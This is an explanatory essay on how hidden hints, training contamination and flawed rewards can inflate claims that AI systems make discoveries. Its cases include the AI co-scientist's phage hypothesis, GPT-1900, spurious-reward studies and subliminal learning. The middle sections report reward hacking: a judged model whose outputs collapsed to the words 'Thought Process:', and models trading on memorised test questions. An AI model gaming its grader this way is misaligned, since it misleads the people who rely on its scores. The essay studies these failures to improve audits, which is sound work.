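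The rules of a program like AM can contain hidden hints, because an author who knows arithmetic may unintentionally write rules that lead to it. Readers can check for this only if the published rules are the ones the program used. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared the thesis's general description of AM with its detailed list of rules and found that the two did not always match. They concluded that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

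Lenat accepted most of the detailed corrections. The thesis listed 243 rules, but in one sense the program had only about 150, because Lenat had often written several rules as a single block of code. He insisted that the control mechanism worked as described and that the passages he had called "hacks" contained knowledge about writing Lisp, AM's programming language, and nothing specific to mathematics. He also strongly agreed with the call for better reporting.

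In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a fuller reply, which asked why AM had appeared to work at all. AM stored each concept as a very short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. Lisp is built from lists and functions that call themselves, which are close to the basic ideas of mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced something meaningful. For example, one program checked whether two lists were equal by comparing them item by item. Removing the item comparison left a program that checked only whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the idea of number. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their programs grew longer and small changes stopped being productive.

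On this account, much of the guidance came from the notation, and an auditor who read only the instructions and the rules would have missed it. The auditor could check better by rewriting the same starting concepts in a language less suited to mathematics and rerunning the program.

### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

A recent case raises the same questions about a language model. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium, and the tail usually fits only one species or strain. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, travel between bacteria in capsids of their own but make no tails. Yet identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London found that this happens because the tailless heads leave the cell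 and attach to the tails of many different phages.

Before publishing this result, the team put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses and can search the web. Two days later it returned five hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked one matched the laboratory's finding.

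Ordinary contamination is unlikely. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team had held back its results because of a pending patent. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had looked at his computer, and Google said it had not.

Hidden guidance is harder to rule out, partly because accounts of the prompt differ. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that the system had "only minimal background information". Horizons lists the research question, the researchers' introduction and their references. Levey, in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, includes "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources. These accounts are compatible if the private document was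 the introduction. But an introduction and a reference list can both guide a reader without mentioning the result, because scientists write the introduction to lead readers towards a finding and choose a few dozen relevant papers from an enormous literature for the reference list.

The laboratory had also published part of the idea. The title of its 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had received this paper. In 2023 the team still believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system therefore had to add that the elements steal tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

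This step may still have been difficult, since the laboratory's researchers had the same information and did not immediately see the connection. Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, reports that other leading models did not produce the hypothesis. This is a useful control because a prompt that gave the answer away should have helped those models too, if they had the same documents and could search as widely.

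The comparison between two days and a decade is much weaker. The decade included the experiments, while the system only had to propose a hypothesis and started from papers the laboratory had written in the meantime. Google DeepMind suggests that the insight would have saved Penadés's team years if he could have taken it back in time, but a system asked in 2015 would not have had the 2023 paper.

The case is good evidence that the system could combine published findings into a correct hypothesis its users had not published, but only weak evidence that it could make the kind of leap the Einstein Test is about. Benrimoh and colleagues nevertheless call the case a valuable proof of concept. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper" than a full technical account, and that other scientists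 could not easily repeat it without Google.

### Measuring a hint in bits

Bits, which measure how surprising a text is to a model, can also measure the size of a hint. A hint that halves the number of possible answers is worth one bit. If an astronomer is looking for a law that connects two of ten measured variables, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. A hint that names the right pair is worth log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

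The program had less left to do. Suppose the law is that *D*ᵃ/*P*ᵇ is constant, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 1 to 4. That gives 16 formulas, but some are equivalent (if *D*/*P* is constant, so is *D*²/*P*²), leaving 11 different laws. Choosing among 11 takes about 3.5 bits. So of the 9 bits needed to get from ten variables to Kepler's law, the people who prepared the table supplied 5.5.

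The result depends on what the auditor counts as a possibility. With 20 variables the hint would be worth 7.6 bits. The calculation also treats all pairs as equally likely, but an astronomer might already suspect a link between distance and period. The more general formula is

size of hint = log₂ (probability of the right answer with the hint / probability without it).

If the astronomer already gave that pair a probability of one in four, naming it adds only 2 bits.

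Nobody can list the possible answers to most scientific problems, including the co-scientist's question. In these cases, an auditor can estimate the probabilities of success with and without the hint by running the model many times each way. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts without the hint and 32% with it, the hint made success 16 times as likely and was worth 4 bits. If the model never succeeds without the hint, the auditor can only set a lower limit on the hint's value. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 3%, so a success rate of 48% with the hint would mean the hint was worth at least 4 bits.

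### Showing the system only part of the problem

If a system can answer without seeing a part of the problem it should need, the rest of the problem contains a hint. The clearest example is RAVEN, a set of computer-generated puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty, and the solver must work out the pattern and choose the missing picture from eight options.

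The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute gets the answer without looking at the grid.

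Sheng Hu and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training neural networks on the eight options alone. They also made a corrected version, I-RAVEN. Its generator changes up to three attributes and includes every combination of right and wrong values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. Each value then appears four times, so counting values doesn't reveal the answer. In the table below, ResNet is a standard image-recognition network, and CoPINet is a network designed for these puzzles. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

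| Network and input | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, options only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |

On RAVEN, CoPINet scored slightly higher without the grid than with it, and both scores were above the human score of 84%. On the corrected benchmark, CoPINet's score on whole puzzles fell by half, to 46%. That is still far above guessing, so the network could use the grid to some extent, but much less than its original score suggested.

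A score near chance is less informative than one above chance, because it shows only that these particular networks found no shortcut in the options. A stronger network might find one. The test also misses hints that depend on two parts of a problem together, such as a question whose wording points to one row of a table. For a rediscovery test, an auditor could give the model the column headings and the question but no numbers. A model that still answers with Kepler's law has either recalled it from training or guessed it from the choice of columns.

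### Adding facts and removing hints

An auditor can measure how much the selection of facts helped a program by adding other facts and testing it again. For Kepler's law, the auditor could add eight columns to the table and see how often the program still finds the right pair. A drop in the success rate shows how much the selection helped, but it does not prove that the original problem was unfair, because a larger table is harder for anyone and contains more accidental patterns.

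Extra facts added to a problem have to look as relevant as the ones needed to solve it. Kepler spent years trying to explain the planets' distances with regular solids and musical harmonies. Someone writing a problem about his work today would probably leave these ideas out as absurd, which would spare the solver the false trails Kepler followed. Taking the extra facts from books of the period is safer than inventing them.

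Testers can find out which hints mattered by removing them separately and together. In the co-scientist case, they could repeat the run without the 2023 paper, without the introduction, and without both. The last run is necessary because either document may be enough on its own. If both mention stolen tails, the system may fail only when both are removed. With five possible hints there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each needs several runs because a language model's answers vary.

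Another experiment with the co-scientist shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Gottweis and colleagues used it to look for existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia. In the first round, oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In the second, the system worked without expert feedback or other outside input, and one of the three drugs that experts then selected had a clear effect. The success rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the loss of human help may not be the reason. The second round was also harder, because it required drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, and eight drugs are too few to support a conclusion.

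### Problem-setters who do not know the answer

The most thorough protection is to have someone who does not know the solution write the problem, just as Pfungst tested Clever Hans with questioners who did not know the answers. For a historical discovery, testers can use a question written before the discovery, perhaps in a review article or a prize competition. The wording then contains the confusions of the period as well as its knowledge.

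Levey reports that the Imperial team asked the system a question they had already answered in the laboratory, because they realised that checking its answers to an open question could take years. The same people therefore knew the solution, chose the background material and judged whether the answer matched.

Testers could give these jobs to different people. A microbiologist from another laboratory could write the question and choose the reading from the public literature, and the team that knew the answer could do the grading. The choice of topic would still be a hint, because the outsider could infer from it that the question has an answer and that existing evidence might lead to it. To hide this, the laboratory could hand over 20 open questions from its field, having secretly solved only one. The outsider would prepare all 20 in the same way, and the system would attempt them all. This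 would withhold the log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information that choosing a single question reveals.

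## Hints in curricula, synthetic examples and rewards

A model can learn the expected answer to a test question from training that never mentions the question, because training teaches it which kinds of answer suit which kinds of problem. If the developers hope for a particular discovery, the practice problems, example answers and rewards they choose can all favour it.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and astronomers explained this by finding a new planet, Neptune, which left Newton's theory intact. Mercury strayed too, and several astronomers searched for another planet, but the explanation turned out to be general relativity. If a developer trains a model on twenty historical anomalies, none of them about Mercury, and each one overturned the accepted theory, the model will learn to respond to an anomaly by giving up a basic assumption. On the Mercury problem,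 that habit keeps it from searching for a planet that does not exist. A fairer set would include plenty of cases like Uranus, because physicists in 1900 could not tell which of their puzzles required a new theory.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026) is a good experiment to audit because it has most of the possible leaks and Hla has published many of the intermediate versions. The model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion weights. Hla pre-trained it on about 22 billion tokens of English text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and next trained it to follow instructions using examples written by a modern model. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning on "contradictions", observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

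The pre-training text came from digitised books and American newspapers. Hla's filter rejected any document that contained a word clearly from after 1900, such as "photon" or "transistor", five or more references to years after 1900, or three or more ambiguous words, such as "quantum" and "radiation". A document with four such references and none of these words would pass. In the model card for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla concedes that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla built the stricter version from a base limited to earlier text and also filtered its physics texts for anachronisms. This is the right remedy, but the card gives no test score, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model kept its abilities.

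**The physics texts.** This stage matters more than its size suggests because the texts are all on the subject of the test and the model goes through them repeatedly (five times in the stricter version). According to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics texts used for the main line of models date from before 1905, not 1900. In those five years, physicists published work on three topics that Hla tests the model on. Planck introduced fixed amounts of energy in late 1900 to explain blackbody radiation, the light that a hot object gives off. In 1902 Lenard reported that brighter light does not give more energy to the electrons it knocks out of a metal, and Rutherford and Soddy proposed that radioactive atoms turn into other elements. Hla also trained a sibling model on text up to 1905 and writes in the card for *GPT-1905* that it "knows of Planck's early work". The physics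 texts could therefore contain an answer, though Hla's cards do not establish that any of them does.

Hla used 32,489 question-and-answer pairs as instruction data, after removing those with strong opinions, political positions or "period-inappropriate moral judgments". That last filter suggests that some of the pairs reflected the modern author's attitudes. The card describes no similar filter for physics. One would be hard to write, since a modern model asked to play a Victorian physicist might express doubts about the ether that few physicists had in 1890, using only words that existed then. Levine and colleagues avoided modern instruction data at this stage for talkie.

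The version Hla saved after the physics texts is therefore the last one from before a modern model took part. Whatever it can do must come from the texts or from the wording of the test. It cannot follow instructions reliably, so an auditor would have to present each problem as an unfinished passage, perhaps an essay that describes an experiment and stops before the explanation. This format probably understates the model's ability, but a correct explanation from this version would be much more interesting than the same one after reinforcement learning.

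Each contradiction problem used in training presents an observation that classical physics cannot explain, so the set has the same bias as the twenty anomalies. In the card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla reports a physics evaluation score of 0.58 but does not say which topics, if any, were kept out of training. If a model practises on the photoelectric effect and then answers a differently worded question about it, the test measures how well it learned from the training problems.

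Hla's test prompts list the classical assumptions behind a problem, one of which is false. This is a large hint, because scientists often fail to notice that they are making an assumption. Before 1905, hardly any physicist would have listed "two observers always agree on whether events are simultaneous" among the premises of mechanics. With five assumptions on the list, a model that picks one at random is right a fifth of the time. Running the test again without the list would show how much the list helps. A second control would be to list only true assumptions, to test whether the model rejects one even when none is false.

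Hla published the model from step 385 of training because its test score peaked there, which leaks information from the test to the developer. If every saved version had a true score of 0.50 and chance moved each measurement by about 0.05 (one standard deviation), the best of 20 independent measurements would average 0.59. Neighbouring versions resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but Hla also tried several training recipes. *GPT-1900 Drafts*, Hla's list of working models, includes versions 7, 8, 9 and 12 of the contradiction training, in addition to the published 6 and 11. An experimenter who looks at the score between versions is learning from the test, even if the model isn't trained on it. The usual solution is to pick the version with one set of problems and report its score on another.

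### What a judge's grades can teach

Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, was certainly trained on text about photons. GPT-1900 has access to the judge's knowledge only through the effect of its grades, but grades alone can pass on knowledge, just as a player in the children's game of hot and cold can guide another to a hidden object by saying only "warmer" or "colder". Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of a million.

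Hla used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. After each attempt,

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of log *p*(attempt),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that attempt. An attempt with an above-average grade becomes more likely and one with a below-average grade less likely.

Suppose one attempt in 100 describes light as arriving in separate parcels, just because the model's phrasing varies. The judge passes those attempts and fails the other 99. If each round of training doubles the odds of the parcel answer, they rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, and the model gives that answer 56% of the time. No text about photons has entered the training data, but the judge's grading has taught the model to prefer a phrase it first produced by chance.

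The judge cannot reward an answer that the model never gives, which limits how far rewards can guide the model. Partial credit weakens that limit. If the judge gives a few points for doubting the wave theory, and more for suggesting that energy comes in lumps, it can lead the model step by step to an answer it would never have reached in one go.

A judge that knows the accepted theory can reward an idea for resembling it before the idea has predicted anything. Experiments also select among physicists' guesses, but they do so by testing predictions. A reward computed from measurements available in 1900 would be much easier to defend, though it would require the model to produce numbers, which would be hard for a model with 3.3 billion weights.

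Judges also reward phrases that contain no knowledge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, describes a model whose judge approved answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, a grader scored the individual steps of an argument, and rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward. Rephrasing is an easy check for a rediscovery test too. If "light comes in definite quantities" passes and a plainer statement of the same idea fails, the judge is responding to the vocabulary.

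Adding more judges helps less than expected. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. The judges would also share the same hindsight, because all of them were trained on modern physics.

### Rewards that contain no information

A rise in the score after reinforcement learning does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that had little or no connection to the right answer. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

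| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Chance (half of all attempts) | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| An answer inside the required box | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' cut-off dates, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Most of these rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo, two other model families, and sometimes made them worse.

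Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which stops the model from changing too fast. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question, so without clipping, the updates from random rewards should cancel out. In each round, clipping discards any update that would move a token's probability further outside a band, typically 20% either side of its starting value.

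*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. A token that starts at a probability of 50% has a clipping band from 40% to 60%. Below 40% only upward updates count, and above 60% only downward ones, so the token tends to stay near where it started. A token that starts at 85% has a band from 68% to 102%. Below 68% only upward updates count, but the token can never go above the band because no probability can exceed 100%, so the downward correction never happens. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already strongly favours. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

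They also identified a habit that this process might strengthen. Before the extra training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't execute the code, so it predicted the output itself. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. To check that the habit mattered, the team made the model open every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered the score of one of the Llama models by 22.

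### Memorised questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling the problems. They showed it the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

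This is strong evidence that the older questions were in Qwen's training data. From the same partial questions, Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was new at the time, Qwen scored 2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the Qwen developers' own technical report acknowledges possible contamination from similar training and test problems.

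To find out whether memory explained the gains, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not be in anyone's training data. They wrote a program that generates long sums from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with 1 to 20 steps. Then they trained Qwen on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300. A reward for being exactly right would almost never have been paid out, so they gave partial credit for coming close:

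reward = 1 − ½ min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where *a* is the model's answer, *b* the correct one and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 to a sum whose result is 100 loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, and so earns about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or wrong rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on five-step sums and hardly at all on ten-step ones. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, performance collapsed. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

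The completion rates are more convincing than that conclusion. Novelty is not the only difference between long sums and competition problems. Long sums also leave little room for choosing a better strategy, so a reward that only brings out a good habit would help less with them. AIME 2025 is a closer match to the old tests, and the small gains there support Wu and colleagues, but it has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

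Part of the gain also has a more mundane explanation. Qwen's base model had never been trained on the chat template (the fixed layout that marks who is speaking), and it did much worse with the template than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers in this field, arguing that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model given a standard prompt and a few worked examples, which requires no training.

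Research in 2026 has not settled the mechanism. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, compared Qwen before and after training with spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the text as a whole, as one would expect if it were learning to jump from a question to a stored answer. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The team then copied internal signals from the trained Qwen into the original, one layer of the network at a time. This restored the correct answers up to layers 18 to 20, then abruptly stopped working. The team could also raise or lower the score on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this region.

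The neuron experiment is good evidence that these layers help to produce the new answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers come from memory, because Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have become able to solve some of those questions for another reason. MinervaMath showed one of the largest gains in their experiments, yet Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its questions in the test by Wu and colleagues. Either the model had memorized those questions in a form that the completion test misses, or something besides memory raised the score.

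*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence for other causes. Its experiments replaced the maths problems with strings of random tokens and gave random rewards. The results for OLMo and Llama, as well as Qwen, differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with a short instruction to solve a maths problem. The tokens contained no question to remember, so the instruction must have made the difference, presumably by prompting maths problem-solving habits that random rewards could then strengthen.

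The most plausible reading is that random rewards amplify whatever a model already tends to do, and that for Qwen this included useful habits as well as reciting old answers. Both are a problem for an audit of novel reasoning, because a model's score on a discovery task may rise during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the content of the judge's grades. Only comparison with a run that uses meaningless grades can show whether this has happened.

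### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic examples might also carry information that no reader could find in them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except plain lists of numbers, then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

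The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started training from the same weights. Showing the student the lists in its prompt, without training on them, did not produce the effect either.

A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Let teacher and student start with the same weights, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*. For any set of inputs, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step towards imitating those outputs, its weights change by *s* = *c JᵀJd*, where *c* is a positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

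*d* · *s* = *c* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about, even if they are just lists of numbers. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer *Jd*, and the argument fails.

Subliminal learning therefore probably didn't affect Machina Mirabilis, since Hla trained GPT-1900 from scratch with its own architecture. Hidden signals in a modern model's examples should have no effect on it, so the main concern is the visible content of the examples. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next. If the first version has trained on leaked test questions, a search of its output for those questions might find nothing. It is much less clear whether the answer to a specific question can pass this way than whether a broad preference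 can. In a demonstration with a small network, though, a student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating outputs unrelated to digits.

### Authors who have seen the test

Indirect contamination is probably more common. A developer can remove a benchmark from the training data, then ask another model to write practice problems. If that model has seen the benchmark, some of its problems may be close copies of the test questions. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues found rephrased test questions in a public set of programming exercises that OpenAI's models had generated. A developer who downloads such a set may not know that it contains test questions.

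Even a low rate of copying can contaminate a training set. If one in 5,000 generated problems is a close copy of a test question, a set of 100,000 contains about 20 copies. If each copies a different question, they cover 4% of a 500-question test. Having a model write the problems from scratch doesn't help, even if the model has a reputation for originality, because it has no record of where the content of its problems comes from.

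Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, show that the measured benefit of a training method can depend on the choice of test problems. They generated over 2,500 physics problems with the help of leading language models and trained a small model on them, either by having it imitate a larger model's worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answer. Both methods improved the score on every set of problems, but the gains from imitation were mostly on synthetic problems like those in training, while reinforcement learning carried over better to problems that people had written.

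A gain only on the synthetic problems could mean that the model has learned the topics and phrasing the generator uses most often. A gain on the human-written problems is better evidence, but it does not rule out indirect contamination. Woodward and colleagues took many of those problems from textbooks, lecture notes and research papers, and the language models that helped write the training set were probably trained on some of the same sources. A model can also inherit contamination from its base model. The small model in this study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it may have inherited memorised material from MATH-500, though this would be of little use in quantum field theory.

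### Separating the causes

Each suspected source calls for a comparison that changes one thing. The later in the process a suspected leak occurs, the less the auditor has to rebuild. For an experiment like Hla's, the main comparisons would be these:

| Suspected source | Comparison | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions listed in the prompt | Leave out the list, or list only true ones | New test runs |
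| Picking the best version | Score the chosen version on unused problems | New problems and test runs |
| The judge's knowledge | Shuffle the grades among the attempts | New reinforcement learning |
| Choice of contradictions | Hold back whole topics, and add puzzles that classical physics can solve | New reinforcement learning |
| Modern instruction pairs | Take the pairs from old books | New instruction tuning and everything after it |
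| Later text | Filter more strictly | New training from the start |

Shuffling the grades is the most informative of the easier tests. It keeps the number of good and bad grades the same but breaks their connection with the answers. Suppose a model scores 0.30 before reinforcement learning, 0.58 after training with real grades and 0.50 after training with shuffled ones. Then 0.20 of the 0.28 gain did not depend on the judge's knowledge. The remaining 0.08 did, but it could reflect either good physics or hindsight. Replacing the judge with a check against measurements from the period would help separate the two. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this sort of meaningless reward as a routine control. The test needs more than one run because the results of training on noise vary widely between runs.

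As with hints in a prompt, the auditor should remove the list of assumptions and the knowledgeable judge both separately and together, since either may provide enough guidance on its own.

At Hla's scale, even the most expensive comparison is affordable. Pre-training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 3.29 billion weights on 22 billion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, a common AI chip, would need about 300 hours at 40% of its top speed, or around $900 at $3 an hour. Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion weights and 18 trillion training tokens, would need almost 1,900 times as much computation, or about $1.7 million for a single run. With the largest models, outsiders can seldom do more than change the prompt.

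## Searching training data for test questions and close copies

If developers publish their training data, an auditor can search it directly for the test questions. The leading companies keep theirs secret, so most of the evidence comes from a few open models. The most useful is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 together with its training text. Exact copies are easy to find, but it is harder to decide how different a text can be and still count as a copy.

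### Matching runs of words

The standard method compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens.

1. Remove the capitals and punctuation from each test question and list every run of *n* words in it.
2. Store these runs in a lookup table.
3. Go through the training text once and look up each run of *n* words in the table.
4. For each training document, calculate what share of a question's runs it contains, and flag the document if the share is above a chosen threshold.

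Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question: "Three lighthouses flash every 6, 10 and 15 seconds. They flash together at midnight. How many seconds pass before they next flash together? Give your answer as a single whole number without units." The question has 33 words, so it contains 33 − 8 + 1 = 26 runs of eight consecutive words.

A training document might ask about buses that leave a depot every 6, 10 and 15 minutes and all set off at noon. The solution is the same as the test question's, because both ask for the smallest number divisible by 6, 10 and 15, which is 30. But the longest run of words they share is "every 6, 10 and 15", so a search for runs of eight words finds nothing. Replacing just four well-placed words in the original question would also defeat the search, because it breaks all 26 runs.

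Another document might ask for the area of a field and end with the same instruction to give a single whole number without units. That ten-word sentence contains three eight-word runs, so an auditor who flags any match would get a false alarm. Requiring half of the runs to match would prevent this but still miss the bus example. Searching for five-word runs would catch the bus example but produce many more false alarms.

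Text that a model has never seen often shares many phrases with its training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared the Pile, a large public training collection, with similar text from outside it. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words or tokens) in Wikipedia articles from outside the Pile also occurred in it. The figure was 39.3% for scientific preprints and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

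### A published audit

In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason better by having it reflect on its own mistakes. They checked for leaks by searching for any run of eight tokens that a test question shared with their training set, OpenThoughts-3.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 3 |
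| DeepScaleR | Competition mathematics | 1,200 | 0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 448 | 0 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Logic | 1,572 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 240 | 0 |

The three matches were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Leaving out those questions lowered the MATH-500 score from 81.2% to 81.0%.

The zeros are surprising for such a strict rule. A phrase like "How many apples does she have left?" is about eight tokens long, and GSM8K has over a thousand questions in this style. Perhaps OpenThoughts-3 contains very little such text, or perhaps the search was less strict than described. The count of 448 questions for GPQA Diamond also looks wrong, since that is the size of the main GPQA set and Diamond has 198. This doesn't affect the result, because the main set includes the Diamond questions.

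A more serious limitation is that the audit covers only the last part of training. Liu, Shi and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, whose pre-training data is secret, and an older Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word. They still call their DeepScaleR result a "contamination-free reference point".

### The Olmo 3 filter

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much larger search. The developers filtered the data for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses a smaller amount of better text. They focused on this stage because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. To save time, their program looks up runs only at regular intervals. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring runs on both sides and removes the document if enough of them also match.

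The first version failed to remove SQuAD, a reading test, because of an error in preparing the text. It also handled DROP badly, because DROP's questions are short and refer to a separate passage. The team fixed this by checking questions, answers and passages separately. Such errors are easy to miss because a broken filter can produce a count of zero, just as a working filter does on clean data. An easy precaution is to add a few known copies to the data and check that the filter finds them.

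The final version found complete test sets. Many came from Flan, a popular collection whose makers had put benchmark questions into templates to create training examples. The team then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The model trained on unfiltered data scored clearly higher on DROP and some other benchmarks. But finding a question in the training data does not establish that it raised the score. GSM8K had leaked completely, and the model trained on filtered data still did better on it. The developers of another open model had seen the same result and attributed it to a difference in layout between the leaked questions and the test.

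### Searching by meaning

To find the bus question, an auditor has to compare what the texts mean. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

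The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The auditor computes a vector for every question and every training text, and retrieves the most similar texts for each question. A person or a judge model then decides which of them share the question's solution. This step is necessary because a question about the height of three lighthouses might well score higher than the one about buses.

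In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the Olmo 3 post-training data and a random 1% of the pre-training text this way, about 260 gigabytes altogether. "Soft contamination" is their term for training on close copies. Computing the vectors took about two days on eight H100 chips, which would cost roughly $1,150 at $3 an hour per chip. Searching all the pre-training text would cost about 100 times as much.

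One study searched training data for copies of questions from four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises, CodeForces contains programming competition problems, MuSR contains murder mysteries and other stories that require several steps of deduction, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. For each MBPP and CodeForces question, Gemini 3 Flash checked 100 highly similar texts from each of five parts of the data. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then rechecked the texts that Flash had accepted as copies.

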